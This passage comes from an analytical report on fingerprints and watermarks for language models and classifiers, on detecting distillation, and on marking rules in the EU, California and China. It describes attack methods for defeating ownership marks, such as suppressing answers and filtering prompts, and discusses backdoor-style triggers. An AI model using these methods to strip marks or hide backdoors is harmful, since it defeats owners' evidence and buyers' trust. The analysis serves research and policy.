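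An owner can also search for a string of tokens that makes this particular model give an unusual answer. ProFLingo, for example, finds a prefix that makes the model give wrong answers to common-sense questions such as where the sun rises. These strings are adversarial examples for language models, and finding them doesn't require changing the model.

Many schemes that their designers call fingerprints are model watermarks, because the owner trains or edits the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, much as Adi and colleagues did with pictures. Of the ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues attacked, only ProFLingo and RoFL leave the model unchanged. Like those two, MergePrint starts by searching for strange prompts, but it then trains the model to respond to them.

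### Ten schemes against a hostile host

In Nasery and colleagues' threat model, the thief has the weights and runs the model as a service. The owner can only send queries. The thief knows how the scheme works but not the secret prompts, and has no other model of equal quality. They designed four attacks:

- **Suppressing the answer.** The service blocks the most likely first words of a reply and words that resemble them. A stronger version looks ahead at several possible replies and blocks the words they share.
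- **Looking for overconfidence.** A model that has memorised a response gives it an unusually high probability. The service can therefore suppress only suspiciously confident answers, which does less harm to ordinary replies.
- **Filtering strange prompts.** A small language model measures how improbable each prompt is, and the service refuses the most improbable ones.
- **Learning the statistics.** If the mark is a preference for certain words, the thief estimates that preference by comparing the model's word probabilities with another model's, and then counteracts it.

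The table shows the share of the owner's queries that failed. Where Nasery and colleagues checked replies in several ways, it gives the result for a lenient check, which accepts a close match or the secret response anywhere in the reply. Quality is average accuracy on four benchmarks, relative to the model without the attack.

| Scheme | Planted? | Owner's queries that failed | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
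| ProFLingo | No | 100% | Minimal |
| RoFL | No | 100% | None |
| MergePrint | Yes | 100% | Minimal |
| Instructional fingerprints | Yes | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit fingerprints | Yes | 100% | Under 10% |
| Chain & Hash | Yes | 95% | Under 6% |
| FPEdit | Yes | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Yes | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Minimal |
| Domain-specific watermark | Yes | 65% | 8% |

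Nasery and colleagues claim to have completely bypassed all ten schemes, but this is too strong for the last four, because an owner doesn't need every query to succeed. Chain & Hash was tested with 128 secret prompts, so a 5% success rate leaves about six matches with randomly chosen words, and an unrelated model would rarely produce even one. EditMF plants facts about fictitious novels. On Llama, about five of the 16 secret characters would still be recognisable, and nobody else's model would produce their names.

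The domain-specific watermark gives the owner even better evidence. The owner trains the model to favour certain words when it writes about one subject, such as health. After the attack, 35 of 100 replies still had a p-value below 0.01, compared with about one expected by chance. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) introduced the scheme and reported that the mark survived every test, including fine-tuning and paraphrasing of the output. Nasery and colleagues had more success against it because they could learn the favoured words from text on other subjects, where the preference also appeared.

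The owner can't easily make the planted prompts less conspicuous. Training the response less strongly keeps the model from being overconfident, but it also makes the response easier to erase with ordinary fine-tuning. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) considers another threat, in which a thief combines several stolen models, each with different secret prompts, so that none of the owners can verify theirs.

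The two real fingerprints again conflict with adversarial robustness. Developers have proposed the same filter for improbable prompts as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. A host who installs the filter to protect the model would also block the owner's test, perhaps without knowing the test exists. A model trained to resist improbable prompts might not have the fingerprint at all.

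*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for LLMPrint, which uses optimised prompts to reveal which of two words a model prefers. A thief who knew the prompts and word pairs could reverse the preferences by fine-tuning and escape detection completely. When the thief knew only the general method, nearly all copies remained detectable. But these attacks changed the model's preferences without filtering its inputs. LLMPrint finds its prompts with the same optimisation method as ProFLingo and RoFL, so the filter might stop it too.

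### Models trained on another model's answers

Developers often train a model on a stronger one's answers, a process called distillation. When they do it without permission, it is a form of model extraction. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for evidence of distillation in ordinary answers, with no watermark. They compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. For an answer y from a possible teacher, the score is

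ℓ_earlier(y) − ℓ_suspect(y)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token. A high score means that the answer has become more probable since the earlier version, as it would if the suspect had trained on that teacher's writing.

With four possible teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 models that the team had distilled, in one case after only 32 training examples. Without the earlier version as a reference, the suspect's probabilities were useless for two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models. But when the team used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This seriously limits the method for owners' rivals and outside auditors, because many commercial models don't show their full reasoning.

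Establishing that distillation happened at all is also harder than picking the teacher from a list that contains it. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without any examples from the teacher in question, accuracy was 60.5%. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test falsely matched 5 of the 19 models to another candidate. The test also requires the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model. They found signs that QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, but they call this preliminary because real models may have several teachers that have also learned from one another.

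Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, calibrate a similar test by training some models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried it with only one teacher.

Some signals are tied to a subject and reach the student only if the thief asks about that subject. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a signal tied to mathematics appeared in none of 100 test answers when the student had trained on no mathematics questions. When 5% of its training questions were about mathematics, the signal appeared in 57 answers, above the pass mark of 22.

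The owner of a teacher model can strengthen the evidence by watermarking the model's answers. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable preference for certain tokens in a model trained on the marked text. The owner does plant something here, but only in the teacher's output. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

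Chang and colleagues' test converts texts into gradients, the directions in which a small fixed model's weights would change to make those texts more probable. It removes the directions that unmarked models share, then checks whether the suspect model's answers are closer to text marked with the owner's key than to text marked with any of 999 decoy keys. If the owner's key ranks first, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. At that false-positive rate, the test detected 79% of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark used the shortest context and 45% when it used the longest. An earlier test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

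These results are for students trained entirely on marked mathematical reasoning and asked about mathematics. With the longest context, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training texts carried the mark. Detection was also weak when the questions were about programming or general conversation.

Chang and colleagues' results contradict their claim that a thief can avoid detection only by giving up the copied ability. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning texts raised the students' mathematical accuracy by 4.8 points, while detection fell to 3% at a 5% false-positive rate, even with the shortest context. An older test that examines the weights still detected 92% of these students, but it used the thief's own training texts, which an owner would rarely have.

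## What can provenance and ownership rules reasonably demand?

The European Union, California and China all require companies to mark what their AI systems generate. These rules cover labels and output watermarks, but none requires a model watermark or fingerprint, or sets a standard for proving that one model is a copy of another.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, to those already on the market since 2 December. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency*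 (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) prescribes two hidden marks for most files. One is digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file that reveals tampering, and the other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which should remain if someone strips the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs neither mark. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate.

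Some of the code's terms are misleading for readers who come from research on stolen models. "Model watermarking" here means adding a watermark to the output as the model generates it. "Fingerprinting" means storing compact descriptions of outputs for later lookup. "Adversarial robustness" concerns attacks on the marks and their detectors, not whether a classifier keeps giving correct answers.

California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to producers of generative systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. Users can choose whether to add a visible label, but the provider must always include a hidden one. The hidden label contains the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier (Mayer Brown, 2025). The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency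 Act* requires this label to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The law is now in operation, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that each provider must also offer a detection tool, which only has to recognise content from that provider's own system.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025). Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires service providers to put a hidden label in each file's metadata but only encourages them to add a watermark. It sets no standard for how hard the label must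 be to remove. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official explains that the rules don't rely solely on complex watermarks because platforms differ in technical capacity and costs must stay manageable. Nearly any company can add a metadata label, but taking a screenshot is enough to lose it.

### Published weights

The rules do little to stop people who download a model's weights from leaving out the program that adds the mark. The EU duty falls on providers of systems, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 clarify that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*. The first draft of the code suggested encoding marks in the weights of open models, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), but the final version only encourages developers to build in a model-level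 watermark. The code requires signatories' terms of use to prohibit removing metadata, but a note in the documentation is enough for systems and models under open-source licences.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, went further and proposed that developers mark base models during training, that people who fine-tune them preserve the mark where technically feasible, and that hosting platforms keep or add marks. For text, the exception for technical feasibility would apply very often. None of the weight-based watermarks that Gloaguen and colleagues compared survived all of quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning, so someone who adapts a model in good faith may be unable to avoid erasing its mark.

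From 1 January 2027, California will bar hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative system that doesn't place the required labels. A host can check this by running the system as the developer uploaded it, but not what people do after downloading it. The word "knowingly" also limits how much the host has to investigate. China's Article 5 addresses service providers and doesn't mention published weights.

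### From legal wording to a test

Strong watermarks are impossible under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, so the EU and Californian rules depend on their exceptions for what isn't technically feasible. The phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies who is trying to remove the watermark. The Adaptive text watermark, for example, almost always survived the replacement of single words but often failed when an attacker rewrote the whole document.

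Bontcheva and colleagues come closer to defining a test by listing the edits that marks and detectors together must withstand: compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. Companies must also assess attacks that remove a mark or copy it onto other content. But the code calls for "low error rates" without setting a threshold, and companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so two companies could both report success after tests of very different difficulty.

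The glossary also explains "error rate" only in terms of false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero by that measure, so a test must also count missed marks. The code's reliability rules require samples of marked content, which make it possible to count them.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most content on a large platform may carry no mark. Suppose a platform checks a million unmarked items and 10,000 marked ones with a detector that has a 1% false-positive rate and detects 90% of marked items. It would flag 10,000 unmarked items and 9,000 marked ones, so more than half of the flagged items would be unmarked. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only ten of about 9,010 flagged items would be unmarked.

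Using several detectors increases the chance of a false positive. If 50 companies' detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and err independently, about 40% of unmarked items will set off at least one of them. This matters because the code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One solution it permits is a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. Unmarked content would normally have no signpost, so a platform that followed the signposts would run far fewer unnecessary tests than one that sent every item to every company's detector.

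A low false-positive rate requires longer texts. The table shows roughly how many tokens a detector needs to catch 95% of marked texts, before and after someone replaces a random third of the tokens. It assumes a green-list watermark under which 65% of the tokens are green, compared with 50% in ordinary text. It also assumes that each replacement affects only one token, which understates the effect in many schemes, where a changed token also changes the green list for the tokens after it.

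| False-positive rate | Tokens needed, unedited text | Tokens needed, a third replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 170 | 390 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 380 | 860 |
| 1 in a million | 440 | 1,010 |

The code's threshold of 200 tokens is therefore reasonable only if the text is unedited and the detector often raises false alarms. The code acknowledges that text watermarks are less reliable and lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts. That makes sense for a journalist who treats the result as one clue among several, but a university shouldn't punish a student based on it.

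Demonstrating a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. An auditor who sees no false alarms in 300,000 unmarked samples can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If a scheme draws its key at random, the designer can establish even lower rates by calculating them from the key's randomness instead of measuring them.

### What a testable requirement would contain

DLA Piper advises buyers of generative tools to ask whether marks survive the ordinary transformations in their own workflow, and to get an answer detailed enough for a contract's technical schedule. The same approach would work for a model watermark, which a contract could require even though no law does. The next table gives an example of each, with illustrative numbers that a real contract would adjust to the use.

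| | Output watermark in text | Model watermark in an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Marked texts and 100 queries to the detector, but no key and no equally good unmarked model | The weights and a description of the scheme, but not the triggers |
| Attacker's budget | One dollar of computing per text | A fifth of the training data and a tenth of the original training computation |
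| Changes to survive | Random replacement of a third of the tokens, paraphrase, translation and back | Fine-tuning at any learning rate, pruning, and extraction from the model's answers |
| When removal counts | Reviewers who don't know which text is which rate the result as highly as the original | The copy's accuracy is within three points of the original's |
| Pass mark | The detector catches 95% after random replacement, and 50% after the attacker's best effort, on texts of at least 900 tokens | At least half of 100 randomly labelled triggers still work |
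| False positives | At most 1 in 100,000 | At most 1 in a billion for an unrelated model |
| Side effects | No measurable change in how often the model refuses harmful requests | Accuracy under attack at most two points below that of an unmarked model trained in the same way |

The requirement should specify the number of detector queries, because the detector's answers help an attacker decide when to stop. The EU code makes detectors free and, for content that reaches the general public, mostly open to everyone. It encourages companies to limit the rate of queries, but journalists, researchers and civil society organisations get unlimited free access. A company that tests its watermark against an attacker with no detector is testing an easier case than the one the code creates.

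A rule for images should also limit how easily a watermark can be forged. Training StegaStamp to withstand distortion also made its marks easier to forge, so a requirement that covered only removal would reward a design that makes it easier to frame someone. The code rightly refers to copying attacks, but again gives no number.

Existing rules on marking leave out the last row for the classifier. That row needs an unmarked model for comparison, because a score under attack doesn't show how much the watermark lowered it. It also needs more than one kind of attack, because a watermark that does little harm under L-infinity attacks could still give an attacker a shortcut that changes only a few pixels, as several did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Even with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the difference between two models near 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points from chance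 alone, and training runs vary as well. A two-point limit is therefore about as strict as a test can be without training several models of each kind.

Today's methods partly meet these requirements. By the calculation above, a green-list scheme could satisfy the rule on random replacement, but the best attack on the SIR watermark removed it and preserved the text's quality in nearly half of the reviewed cases. For classifiers, Gan and colleagues' worst-case training does fairly well against fine-tuning and pruning, and Zhu and colleagues' generated triggers do well against extraction. Neither team reported results for every row.

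### Evidence in an ownership dispute

A thief who has seen the triggers can disable them, so an owner should reveal only some of them in each dispute. With ten classes and random labels, an unrelated model matches at least 10 of 20 triggers about seven times in a million. A set of 100 could therefore serve for five disputes, though the first would show every later thief what kind of picture to look for.

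A seven-in-a-million chance of a false match is convincing when other evidence points to one suspect. It is much less convincing if the owner found the suspect by testing 100,000 published models, because about 0.7 unrelated models would match by chance on average. A court should ask how many models the owner tested. An owner who plans to search widely should use all 100 triggers, which make an accidental match far less likely.

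The owner usually holds the key, but may lose it, and nobody else can check it before a dispute. A neutral expert could hold a copy and run the test without showing the triggers to either side's engineers. But the defendant must be able to challenge the test, so its expert would need to see the triggers under a duty of confidentiality. The zero-knowledge proof that Bogdanov and colleagues suggest would avoid disclosure, but it works for their special first layer, not for an ordinary trigger set.

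Timestamps don't stop the false claims that Liu and colleagues describe, because the accuser prepares the adversarial examples in advance. One way a court can counter such claims is to have the expert run the triggers on several independent models trained on similar data. If those models also return the accuser's labels, the suspect model's match is not evidence of copying. This test costs money, and its result depends on which models the expert chooses.

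A registry could also prevent the fraud at the outset by controlling the labels:

1. The owner sends the registry a sealed commitment to the trigger pictures, without labels.
2. The registry then draws a label for each picture from a public source of randomness.
3. The owner trains the model to give those labels.

An accuser gains nothing by preparing pictures that other models classify as "dog", because the draw will usually assign them a different label. The binomial calculation then holds however the suspect model behaves. The registry would have to record every attempt, so that nobody could submit many sets and keep only the luckiest. The procedure doesn't work for triggers with correct labels, such as those of Zhu and colleagues, so owners of such watermarks would still need independent models for comparison.

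A thief can also plant a second watermark in the stolen model and claim to be the owner. Both parties' watermark tests then succeed on the disputed copy. The earlier timestamp favours the real owner, and so does comparing the two parties' own models, because the owner's original carries only one mark and every version the thief can produce probably carries both.

Even a sound match shows only that two models are linked, not that the defendant stole anything. The defendant may have had a licence, or may have bought the model from someone who had none. The EU code's rule for outputs lets anyone who submits content to a detector get a digitally signed result with a hash of the content (a short code that identifies the exact file), an identifier of the detector and the time. An ownership test should leave a similar record, with the number of queries and a hash of every answer, so that the other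 side can check that nobody left out the failures.

### Should a supplier keep a secret trigger?

Developers have good reason to use a trigger set, since it is one of the few kinds of ownership evidence that work when a thief only offers a prediction service. Giving each customer's copy different trigger labels can also reveal who leaked it. A trigger set of a hundred abstract pictures with wrong labels does little direct harm, because customers are unlikely to send those pictures to the model. A trigger set is a backdoor, but a ban on backdoors would be hard to enforce because buyers can't find a well-made one by querying the model. The ban would therefore take evidence away from honest developers without stopping dishonest ones from keeping their backdoors.

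To the buyer, a watermark and a malicious backdoor look the same. A supplier who admits to 100 harmless triggers may have another that works on any input, and the buyer learns nothing about it by testing the 100. A supplier who is allowed to keep secret behaviour in the model can also excuse a discovered backdoor by calling it a watermark. A key that controls the model's output on any input is dangerous even if the supplier is honest, because someone may steal it.

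A mark that lets its holder change the answer on any input, such as a stamp or a signature check, is too dangerous for a model that controls access to a building or decides on loans. A fixed list of trigger pictures, far from any input the model will receive in use, is easier to accept, provided that the supplier tells the buyer it exists and deposits a sealed copy of the full list with an independent assessor. The assessor could check how long the list is and how far the triggers are from ordinary inputs. The deposit wouldn't prove that there are no other triggers, but it would make any hidden behaviour that isn't on the list a breach of contract.

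A buyer who needs more can ask for a checkable proof that the model is stable around its ordinary inputs. The model can still have triggers far from those inputs, so the supplier need not give up the watermark. The supplier could also use evidence that doesn't require the model to give wrong answers, such as the near-identical outputs of Bogdanov and colleagues' scheme or a fingerprint taken from the weights. Neither helps against a service that returns only labels.

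Any future rule that protects model watermarks would need an exception for defences against attacks. The EU code forbids signatories to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks in generated content. If a rule about models used the same wording, it could cover randomized smoothing, fine-tuning and other cleaning methods, which remove an owner's backdoor as well as an attacker's. A buyer should be free to clean a model it is entitled to use, even if that removes the owner's mark.
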